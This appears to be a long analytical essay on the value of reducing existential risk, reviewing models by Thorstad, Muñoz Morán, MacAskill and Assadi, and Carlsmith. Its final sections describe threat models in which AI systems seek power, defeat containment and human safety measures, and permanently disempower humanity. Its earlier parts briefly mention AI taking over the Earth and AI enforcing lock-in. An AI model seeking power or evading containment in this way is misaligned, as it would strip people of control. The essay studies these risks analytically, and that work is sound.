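Growth raises the value of risk reduction far more for optimists than for pessimists, because pessimists don't expect humanity to survive to the best centuries. Thorstad concludes that pessimism and the astronomical value thesis can't both be true in these models. But he never says how many centuries' worth of value counts as astronomical, and with cubic growth the pessimist's figure is three times the 100v that the time of perils gave without growth. His better objection is that cubic growth is unlikely. It would require humanity to start expanding through space soon, in every direction and at a steady speed, while demographic models project a shrinking population.

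An action might also reduce risk in more than one century. In the Simple Model, removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N × v, and cutting risk by a fraction f in every century forever is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. If the risk is 20% per century, halving it permanently is worth 5v and cutting it by 90% permanently is worth 45v. Reducing risk is very valuable only if the reduction is almost complete and permanent, and Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today could still be protecting people in millions of years.

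In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that well-known estimates confuse risk per century with total risk. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth could support 10^16 future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. This is correct if he means total risk over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about two in a million. If the risk is 20% per century, a reduction in total risk that looks tiny requires enormous reductions in risk per century. The calculation would also be correct for a reduction in this century's risk alone if humanity were otherwise sure to survive the billion years, but that again assumes existential security.

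Reducing one risk is also less valuable when other risks are high. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. In one of their models, it cost between $18 and $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad keeps their other figures but adds a total existential risk of 20% per century, and the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If we also assume that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000.

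If risk is constant, anyone who is very worried about AI should value biosecurity less, because AI may destroy the future that biosecurity protects. This effect is much weaker in a time of perils. If the other dangers add up to a 20% risk but last only one century, they reduce the value of preventing a pandemic by about a fifth.

### Will risk fall?

Pessimists usually think that risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. *High risk, low reward* points out that future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Thorstad considers three explanations of why it might fall instead.

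Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither of them explains how becoming wiser would reduce risk so far or so fast. Some countries already contain 5% of the world's population, so a united world would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as one of these countries, and at most 20 times as much reason to reduce existential risk. This calculation covers only the reason to reduce risk and leaves out dangers that come from rivalry itself, such as nuclear war, which unity might remove almost completely.

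The second, economic explanation is that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. In an early model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk first rises and then falls towards zero for this reason. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the time of perils but has several doubts. Risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also direct one towards it. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model answers the first doubt by making risk depend on technology, but it still relies on an ideal planner.

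Finally, humanity might settle other planets, so that no single disaster could kill everyone. This would work well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for total existential risk. An AI system that had taken over the Earth, or people who had released a deadly pathogen, could probably reach Mars too. Colonies around distant stars would be safer but are unlikely to exist for millennia, and the table above shows that a drop in risk that late is worth little.

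These objections do not address the explanation that many pessimists rely on most, which is that AI might end the time of perils. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote, giving the example of AI putting civilisation under the control of something that can manage every other risk, but says the question is too complicated for his paper. Carl Shulman, quoted in the wiki entry *Time of perils*, thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. In the longer passage quoted in *The discount rate is not zero*, he expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop biological threats, local production to make economies easier to rebuild, and aligned AI to block misaligned AI. He adds that aligned AI could also police bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

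Shulman's list meets Thorstad's request for details better than an appeal to wisdom does. But its items are predictions, and some of them could go wrong together. A police system that lasts for billions of years might also be the permanent dictatorship that Greaves worries about. Thorstad's models would leave out this possibility, because they count only extinction as a catastrophe.

Another reply is that much of today's danger may be a step risk. If the 20% comes mainly from building the first very powerful AI systems, humanity has to take that risk only once, and the danger falls afterwards even if nobody becomes wiser. But later technologies could bring new steps. Suppose a 20% risk returns every tenth century and the centuries in between are perfectly safe. Surviving this century is then worth 50v, so halving its risk is worth only 5v. The time of perils therefore makes risk reduction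 hugely valuable only if the present dangers end and new ones become rare.

### The Rethink Priorities model

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* (2023), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the Simple Model by letting risk and value change every year. If r₁ and v₁ are the risk and value in the first year, r₂ and v₂ in the second and so on, the future is worth

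(1 − r₁)v₁ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)v₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)v₃ + …

He also adds *persistence*, the number of years an action keeps risk down. A law might last five years before the next government repeals it, while a shield against asteroids might last thousands.

In his worked example, risk is 0.2229% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and 0.01% a year after that. Every year is equally good, and the universe lasts 10,000 years. Without action, the future is worth about 5,116.5 years like the present one. Halving the risk for the first five years raises this to about 5,145.2, a gain of 28.6 years. The action adds only about half a percentage point to humanity's chance of surviving those five years, but more than 5,000 expected years depend on humanity surviving them.

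Muñoz Morán then combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of value. Risk can be constant, decline exponentially towards a minimum, follow a time of perils, or include two "great filters", which are dangerous periods each followed by a safer one. Value can be constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The table gives his results for an action that cuts risk by 0.01% of its level for 50 years, measured in years of the world as it was in 2023.

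| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 0.25 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 0.33 | 5.6 | 2,030 |
| Time of perils | 0.088 | 9.1 | 1,820 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
| Two great filters | 0.073 | 7.4 | 1,470 | 441,000 | 69,900 |

Assumptions about risk and growth reinforce each other. Replacing constant risk with a time of perils multiplies the result by about 19 if value is constant, and by about 160,000 if it grows cubically. A second great filter lowers the results by only about a fifth. Exponential decline in risk barely raises them with his default settings, so it matters how quickly risk falls and where it stops, not just whether it falls.

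Some figures in the report's text are too high. The text says that, in a time of perils, the action is 11 million times as valuable if value grows cubically as it is if value stays constant, but the table implies about 6 million. The text also gives two billion years as the highest value for actions lasting up to 50 years, but the table gives 546,000 years. The results vary enormously with either set of figures. Even the lowest, 0.0047 years, is worth about 32 million years of healthy life, because Muñoz Morán counts a year of the world as eight billion people with an average quality of life of 0.85.

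Making an action's effect last longer is most useful when the effect would otherwise be brief. With constant risk and value, an action whose effect lasts 50 years is worth 47 times as much as one whose effect lasts a year, but extending the effect from 50 to 2,000 years multiplies the action's value by only nine. In a time of perils, the same extension multiplies the value by less than four. Muñoz Morán doubts that many actions have large effects for more than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later.

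His model leaves out partial catastrophes and futures worse than nothing. He also warns against relying much on particular numbers, because there is so little data to fit the model to.

### A small chance of safety

Muñoz Morán proves that the value of reducing risk is finite in all 20 scenarios, assuming risk never falls to zero. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?*, a summary of the report, concludes that a tiny credence in one scenario therefore can't outweigh the rest. But it can if the value in that scenario is finite but large enough. In the table above, a one in 100 million chance of a time of perils with cubic growth adds more expected value than the entire result for constant risk and value.

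This suggests a reply to Thorstad that doesn't require the time of perils to be likely. A 1% chance of it may be enough. Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that we are so uncertain about the future that we should take high stakes seriously if even one plausible model implies them.

We can test this with the earlier figures. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk stays at 20% forever and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century. Halving this century's risk is then worth

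0.99 × 0.5v + 0.01 × 100v ≈ 1.5v.

This is three times the value in the Simple Model, but not astronomical. If the later risk might instead be as low as one in a million, the same 1% chance makes the action worth about 1,000v.

The probability of the time of perils therefore matters less than how safe the world might become afterwards, but it still needs an argument. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* breaks down the version in which aligned AI ends the danger into 18 premises, including that AI can solve the other existential risks, that it can keep them solved, and that the lives of future animals won't be too bad. The report calls a low credence reasonable, and says that anyone relying on this version alone should be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. If the premises were independent and each were 90% likely, the probability that all 18 are true would be 15%. At 75%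 each, it would be about 0.6%. However, the report says that some premises may be unnecessary and several seem likely to be true or false together, so multiplying their probabilities could give far too low a figure.

*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a sympathetic response to the Rethink Priorities research, agrees that the standard case for reducing existential risk is less simple than it looks. But its author gives most credence to maximising expected value without risk aversion, and so requires only that risk reduction have a high average value across all the scenarios. People who give less weight to tiny chances of enormous value could accept the same model and probabilities and still fund something else.

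Even people who maximise expected value have to decide how quickly their credence in a given later risk falls as that risk gets smaller. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a later risk of 0.1%, a 0.1% chance to a later risk of 0.01%, and so on, dividing both numbers by ten each time. Each possibility adds about 1v to the value of halving this century's risk, so the total depends on how many of these possibilities they include.

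## Turning the Maxipok rule into a testable claim

Thorstad and Muñoz Morán estimated the value of reducing existential risk. Maxipok is the bolder claim that anyone who pursues the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. It therefore ranks that work above every other way of improving the world. A donor who follows it can ignore how good a surviving civilisation would be, provided the result isn't bad enough to count as a catastrophe.

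Bostrom has stated the rule with varying confidence. In 2003 he wrote that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Ten years later he called Maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", and said that the right decision simplifies to following the rule only if "certain assumptions" hold.

Bostrom named one such assumption in reply to Beckstead (2013), who had objected in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's reasoning doesn't favour reducing existential risk over other ways of improving the long-term future. Bostrom answered that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously.

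*Beyond Existential Risk* (William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, 2026) restates the rule and this assumption as exact claims and argues that both are false.

### Splitting an action's impact

MacAskill and Assadi compare every action with a baseline, which is to waste whatever time or money you control. They use these symbols:

- x is the action and b is the baseline.
- P_x is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if you do x.
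- K_x is the expected value of the future if you do x and no catastrophe happens.
- P_b and K_b are the same two quantities for the baseline.

If the future after a catastrophe is worth zero, doing x has an expected value of P_x × K_x, and the baseline has an expected value of P_b × K_b. The action's overall impact is the difference between them. Adding and subtracting P_x × K_b splits this difference into two parts:

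P_x K_x − P_b K_b = (P_x − P_b) K_b + P_x (K_x − K_b).

The first part is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Most of Ord's changes to the value curve would count as trajectory impact.

The paper's main example, called Strong World Government, is set in a future where small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. If governments unite under a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the world government also reduces cultural and moral diversity and locks in more authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all later times. Suppose there are no other risks, and a future without the world government is worth 1 if humanity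 survives. Then the probability of survival is P_b = 0.99 without the world government and P_x = 1 with it, and the value of the future if humanity survives is K_b = 1 without it and K_x = 0.95 with it.

- Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01
- Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05
- Overall impact: −0.04

Maxipok recommends the world government, although it lowers the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

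This result depends on the danger ending with the century. If the 1% risk returned every century and the government kept removing it, the government would prevent a total risk of 5.9% over six centuries. That is more than the 5% loss it causes, so in a long future the government would be the better choice. The example shows that following Maxipok can be harmful, but only with certain numbers.

### What the split depends on

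The split is not unique, because the action's two changes interact. Here the interaction is 0.01 × (−0.05) = −0.0005, which MacAskill and Assadi count as trajectory impact. Counting it as existential impact instead gives +0.0095 for existential impact and −0.0495 for trajectory impact, with the same total.

The difference is trivial here, but not always. Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 40% to 80% and also doubles the value of a surviving future from 1 to 2. By their formula, its existential impact is 0.4 and its trajectory impact is 0.8. If the interaction is counted in the other part instead, the figures swap. For an action this large, which kind of impact is greater depends on the convention chosen.

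The formula also works only if a catastrophe is worth zero, or if every future is measured relative to a catastrophe, as in the graph that accompanies it. If some catastrophes are worse than others, there is a third way to do good, which is to make a catastrophe less bad. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a permanent dictatorship worth −1, and a reform would raise its value to 0 by making life under it bearable. The reform adds 0.1 to the expected value of the future. But it doesn't make the dictatorship less likely or improve any future without one, so it has neither existential nor trajectory impact.

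The split between existential and trajectory impact also depends on how much value an event must destroy to count as a catastrophe. For example, an action might remove a 10% chance of a lock-in that would destroy 80% of the future's value, for a gain of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the threshold is 90%, the lock-in doesn't qualify and the whole gain is trajectory impact. If it is 50%, the whole gain is existential impact. Greaves thought either threshold reasonable, so two people could agree on all of this action's effects and still disagree about whether it supports Maxipok.

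### The exact versions of Maxipok and Dichotomy

The exact version of Maxipok is that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that "near-best" could mean achieving 90% of the maximum possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%.

This claim is testable in that a counterexample would refute it. The choice about a world government would be a counterexample if it ever arose and had high enough stakes, because rejecting the government is the best action overall but achieves none of the available existential impact.

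They call Bostrom's assumption *Dichotomy*. It is the claim that the difference intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe is very likely to fall into one of two clusters, one near zero and the other very high. Under this assumption, no action can move the future outside these clusters.

Maxipok doesn't follow from Dichotomy alone. MacAskill and Assadi add two assumptions, which they consider fairly innocuous:

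- We can meaningfully change the probability that the future lands in the catastrophe cluster.
- Moving a future within its cluster makes very little difference compared with moving it from one cluster to the other.

They argue that if both are true, trajectory impact is always tiny compared with the existential impact available, so almost all the benefit of a near-best action must come from its existential impact.

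But Maxipok follows from these assumptions only if the spread in value among good futures is small compared with the gap between good futures and catastrophes *multiplied by* the change in probability that somebody can achieve. Suppose every good future is worth between 98 and 100 and every catastrophe is worth 0. The spread is only about a fiftieth of the gap, yet moving the good futures from the bottom of their range to the top would add up to 2, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would add only about 1. For Maxipok to hold for a donor who hopes to reduce the risk by one in a million, the good futures would have to be almost equal in value.

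### Would good civilisations converge?

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is an idea Bostrom mentioned, that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve, say, 90%.

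They reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The dictator might discover what is good and not care. A dictator who suspected that moral arguments would be persuasive might avoid hearing them, to keep the same goals. Cultural evolution wouldn't force the dictator to change either. Even in a freer world, people who understood its pressures could coordinate to resist them.

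A more interesting argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose someone's utility is

U = f(s) + g(m),

where s is what they spend on themselves and m is what they spend on moral goods. Each extra unit spent on themselves adds less than the one before, but moral spending goes on adding the same amount. For example, let f(s) be the natural logarithm of s and g(m) be m/1,000. This person spends the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. With 1,000 units they give nothing away, and with a million they give away 99.9%. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak desire to do good could end up directing most of the universe's resources.

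MacAskill and Assadi answer that other desires could grow in the same way. Somebody might want to live as long as possible, or collect star systems as a hobby. One person's wish to be the richest person alive has a natural limit, but that limit disappears when many people compete. People who spend everything on what they think is right may also be wrong about it, and might fill space with temples to their god.

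One reader of the forum version defended convergence by arguing that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to pool their evidence, which should bring their moral opinions closer together. The argument covers only people with that motive, and it shows at most that their opinions will be similar, so they could still agree on a mistake.

### Is there a limit to how good the future can be?

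Dichotomy might also be true because value has an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi discuss theories on which the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is total wellbeing and f always rises but never passes a ceiling. One such function is tanh, which rises quickly at first and then flattens out towards 1. With 3 units of wellbeing the value is 0.995, and increasing wellbeing to 30 units would add less than 0.005.

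They find the idea of a limit intuitive. In their "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives in a peaceful world with a flourishing environment. Their intuition is that we should not trade a guarantee of this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

But the limit has to be in the right place. If it is too high, surviving civilisations will be spread out below it. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, humanity's survival adds almost nothing, and the case for preventing extinction is no longer strong.

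The value of what we do would also depend on how much wellbeing there has been elsewhere, including in ancient societies and alien civilisations. This is odd, and it also undermines the argument for clustering. If the universe already contains a huge amount of wellbeing, anything humanity adds covers only a short stretch of the curve, which is nearly straight. Adding twice as much wellbeing would then be almost twice as good, just as it would be without a limit.

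Bad futures are a bigger problem for this view. Suppose the solar system will be full of beings in excruciating pain, and somebody offers a gamble between painless extinction and a hell with ten times as many victims. MacAskill and Assadi find it plausible that the larger hell is ten times as bad. If so, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (They state this condition the wrong way round, as a chance of extinction below 10%.) More victims would seem to make any bad future worse, so there is no limit to how bad a future can be.

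If goodness has a limit and badness doesn't, futures could lie anywhere from neutral to appalling rather than in two clusters. Also, if a utopia in one star system is nearly as good as anything can be, then with about 10^22 systems within reach, a universe devoted to suffering would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. Even a minuscule chance of such a universe would make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and the theory would imply that extinction is better.

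The same forum reader doubted that this chance is real, because beings who preferred death could end their lives. He thought the main exception was suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. This is a good reason to think such futures unlikely, but with a ratio of 10^22, being unlikely is not enough reason to dismiss them.

### Are the best uses of resources vastly better?

The last argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of matter and energy may produce far more value than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call the best product "valorium". If so, a civilisation would either make valorium or produce almost no value by comparison. If pleasure is what matters, for example, valorium would be whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. This argument needs neither convergence nor a limit.

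*Extremity of the best* is the claim that the average for ordinary good uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best. Ordinary good uses exclude harmful ones and those close to the top.

They reject one quick argument for it, which is that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost none of those arrangements is a car either, yet General Motors makes cars because it aims to. The comparison has to be with the uses of matter that future people are likely to choose.

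The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. If so, extreme pleasures would be less extreme than their causes. Both could be true if pleasure levels off within each kind of experience but some kinds are far better than others.

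None of this comes near a factor of a thousand. The survey compares people's two most intense experiences, so it doesn't show how far either exceeds an ordinary good one. MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. The three days would be better if the best possible experience were much more than a thousand times as good as those moments, yet most people would probably find the ten years at least as attractive. But human imagination may be a poor guide to minds that could be built for happiness, and MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about the claim.

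### Divided resources and divided opinions

MacAskill and Assadi have two objections to Dichotomy that don't depend on which argument people give for it.

Different groups may divide up the future's resources. If valorium is all that matters and its makers control 30% of the universe, the future achieves about 30% of the possible value. Their share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the fraction of possible value achieved could be too. Raising their share from 30% to 33% would increase the future's value by a tenth without preventing any catastrophe.

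The forum reader pointed out that a very fine division could have the opposite effect. Suppose 10,000 groups have equal shares and each independently has a 30% chance of making valorium. The total would almost always fall between 29% and 31% of the maximum, so the futures that avoid extinction would form one narrow cluster. He thought the average would also be hard to influence. If he is right, extinction would again be the main concern. But somebody who could raise every group's chance to 33% would move the whole cluster, which is impossible if Dichotomy is true.

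The other objection is that we don't know whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit or how good the best uses of resources are. Someone who is unsure whether Dichotomy is true should expect a mixture of the two pictures, which generally gives some probability to intermediate outcomes. A donor who is 80% confident in Dichotomy should still count a fifth of the trajectory impact that an action would have if Dichotomy were false. If that impact were ten times as large as the existential impact available, it would still outweigh it after being discounted.

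This reasoning fails if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. Suppose you give a theory a tenth as much credence as its rival, but the best futures are a hundred times as valuable if the theory is correct. The theory then contributes ten times as much as its rival to your expected value. Extremity of the best could therefore dominate people's decisions even if they thought it improbable.

Whether a moral theory has higher stakes because it rates the best uses far above ordinary ones depends on how we compare amounts of value between theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. The stakes are no higher if we assume that all theories agree about the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes, but they are higher if we assume that theories agree about some ordinary difference, such as a stubbed toe. MacAskill and Assadi distrust the second method because it gives more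 weight to a theory the more extreme it is. A theory on which the best uses are a hundred thousand times as good as ordinary ones would outweigh one with a factor of a thousand, a factor of ten billion would outweigh both, and the expected value would have no finite limit. This is a good reason to doubt the method, though it doesn't show that Dichotomy is false.

### Do other changes last?

Maxipok could be right even if Dichotomy is wrong. Perhaps wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over thousands of years, so that only extinction makes a lasting difference. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support a different rule, to maximise the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives. AI systems that replaced humanity would be such a civilisation, so this rule would give no reason to prevent the replacement, which Ord treats as one of the worst existential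 risks.

They also think other changes could last. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since a digital system can copy itself, store backups and check its current goals against the originals. The division of space might also be permanent, because distances between stars are so great that a group could probably defend its star system against a much stronger attacker. Earlier events could then matter by affecting who is in charge when lock-in happens. A dictator who holds power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and in that time develop the AI that makes the regime permanent.

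Forum readers raised doubts about this too. An AI system that keeps learning might come to understand its own goals differently, and one that sometimes acts at random might eventually lose control. The readers didn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, but most of the case for lock-in also lacks such estimates.

MacAskill and Assadi consider a lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In a later forum comment, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars below 1%. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation above 50%, and somewhat lower if the effect also has to be predictable. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the events differ in size. A 50% chance of losing 1% of the future's value is an expected loss of 0.5%, half that of a 1% chance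 of losing everything. To show that trajectory changes deserve as much attention, we would also need to know how large they are and how much anyone can do about them.

### Cotton-Barratt's objection

*Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), a shorter version of the paper posted on the EA Forum on 20 January 2026, discusses what should follow "if Maxipok is false". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had helped to define existential catastrophe in terms of expected value, replied that this was a "type error" because a heuristic can't be true or false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He wrote that the right test is how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics people might use.

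He objected less to the full paper, because it openly replaces Bostrom's rule with an exact version. Even when he broadly accepted Maxipok, though, he wasn't sure he would have accepted that version, which seemed to him much stronger. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding something better and an argument that following that guidance would do more good.

Invented figures show that he is right about the difference. The table covers two separate decisions and expresses each impact as a percentage of the future's value.

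| Decision | Action | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| First | B | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Second | C | 10 | −8 | 2 |
| Second | D | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the first decision, Maxipok recommends A, the best action overall, yet the exact version is false because B achieves 95% of the best overall impact with only 60% of the best existential impact. In the second decision, the exact version is true because D, the only near-best action, has 90% of the best existential impact. But Maxipok recommends C, which does less than a quarter as much good as D.

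So the exact claim can be false even when the rule gives perfect advice, and true even when its advice is terrible. The claim is that the actions which do the most good also reduce existential risk. Somebody choosing an action needs the converse, that the actions which most reduce existential risk also do the most good. If Dichotomy and the two linking assumptions were true, trajectory impact would hardly matter and both statements would hold, so arguments against Dichotomy remove a reason for believing either. Strong World Government is also direct evidence against the converse, though a rule of thumb can be good despite one hypothetical failure.

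Cotton-Barratt also proposed a weaker Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best futures leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would therefore count as existential catastrophes, and people following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. The weaker version allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't.

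His earlier post *Beyond Maxipok* supports this view by arguing that getting close to the best future requires so many correct decisions that nobody would make them all by chance. A great future therefore requires a process that makes good decisions systematically, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right. The post gives little probability to futures of intermediate value, which mostly involve a divided universe, and suggests that trade makes them less likely. MacAskill and Assadi give such futures much more weight, so one of the main disputes is over how groups would divide and trade resources.

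Even so, *Beyond Maxipok* recommends a second target besides avoiding catastrophe, which is to make "good reflective governance" of the future more likely. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe already includes a civilisation permanently missing out on most of its potential, so this target arguably belongs to Maxipok. The post does add practical suggestions, such as encouraging truth-seeking and cooperation, that somebody who heard only "reduce existential risk" might not have thought of.

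### Whether anyone held the exact claim

As of May 2026, MacAskill's latest forum comments don't directly answer Cotton-Barratt. In one, he reports a survey of 16 people at a February meeting on existential security. Ranking areas of work by priority, they put the concentration of human power through AI first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warns that the sample is tiny and probably biased. The survey also can't show whether the respondents had given up Maxipok, since a permanent seizure of power could itself be an existential catastrophe.

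It would be too harsh to say that refuting an exact version of the Maxipok rule refutes something nobody believed. MacAskill and Assadi report that people commonly defend an exclusive focus on existential risk by appealing to two clusters of futures, and Cotton-Barratt agrees that some of Bostrom's writing supports a strong form of the rule. Bostrom's 2003 statement about priorities one to four is hard to read as a modest rule of thumb. But his 2013 version is modest, and a counterexample to a universal claim doesn't refute it.

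MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing Maxipok with work on "grand challenges", meaning events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that make major treaties expire unless governments renew them. Some of these may be excellent ideas, but judging them requires estimates of how good different surviving civilisations would be. Avoiding such estimates was part of Maxipok's appeal. A forum commenter added that rival countries might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in.

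A reader of the newsletter version of *Against Maxipok* complained that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk, when people can't agree on whether to slow AI development or press on. The same complaint applies to grand challenges. Suppose Maxipok would achieve 80% of the possible good because it ignores trajectory impact, while the broader rule would achieve all of it if applied perfectly but only 70% after people's mistakes. Maxipok would then be the better rule, even though its exact version was false. Testing the advice itself would require taking a range of realistic decisions, estimating both kinds of impact for each option, and comparing how well the two rules do when the estimates contain realistically sized errors.

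## Breaking "AI catastrophe" into steps and endpoints

Comparing Maxipok with its rivals requires estimating how likely an existential catastrophe is and how much each option would change that likelihood. Many people who make these estimates worry most about AI, but "AI catastrophe" is too broad to assign a probability to. It could mean a machine that seizes power, a war between countries racing to build advanced AI, or an economy that no longer needs human workers. One remedy is to replace the phrase with a chain of narrower claims that people can dispute one at a time.

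### A fault tree

Engineers assess the safety of nuclear power plants with *fault trees*. They put the outcome they want to avoid at the top and work down through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events directly below it must happen to cause the one above, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI that is far more intelligent than humans in every respect. They considered only one kind of story, in which people build a "seed" AI that designs ever better successors until one of them could dominate the world. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, all of which must hold:

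- this route to superintelligence is possible;
- somebody builds the seed AI;
- attempts to contain it fail;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of these steps would prevent the catastrophe, so people can dispute whether each step would happen and can also try to stop it. For example, review boards for risky research could make it less likely that somebody builds a dangerous seed AI.

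Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities, because they thought that doing so rigorously would take much more research. They also weren't sure how some of the conditions combine. For example, they list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, and connect them with a gate labelled "AND/OR?", because one measure might be enough or all four might be necessary. If each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, if one working measure is enough, and 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, if all four have to work. Two analysts who agreed on each measure's chance of failing could therefore give estimates of overall failure that differ by a factor of more than 90.

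### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain, with 2070 as the deadline. The systems he worries about beat the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would allow them to do. Each probability in the table assumes that all the claims above it are true.

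| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power against our wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look tempting to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
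| The problem grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives separate reasons for each figure. He puts the second claim at only 80% because collections of specialised programs might do the work without any of them planning. He puts the fifth at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of ending human control. An economist could therefore challenge the second figure, or a historian of disasters the fifth, without forming a view on the whole question.

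The chain also reveals disagreements that a single number would hide. Suppose an engineer thinks that safe systems will probably be easy to build but that society could rarely stop an unsafe one, and gives the third claim 20% and the fifth 80%. A historian gives the third 80% and the fifth 20%. If both accept Carlsmith's other four figures, they both arrive at his total of 5.1%. Research that lowered the probability of the third claim by five percentage points would remove a quarter of the total risk by the engineer's estimates, but only a sixteenth by the historian's.

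In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. His update gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had changed his mind about. Raising both of the 40% figures to 57%, for example, would have been enough to bring the total above 10%.

Other researchers have examined the steps separately. An appendix to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with a slightly different list of claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training. People can look for evidence of this claim now, but nobody can observe in advance whether the final premise is true.

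### Decisive and accumulative risk

In both chains, AI systems gain power over humanity. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such accounts leave out another path to catastrophe. She calls a risk *decisive* if an abrupt, large-scale event would lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline. She calls it *accumulative* if many smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until a trigger caused an unrecoverable collapse.

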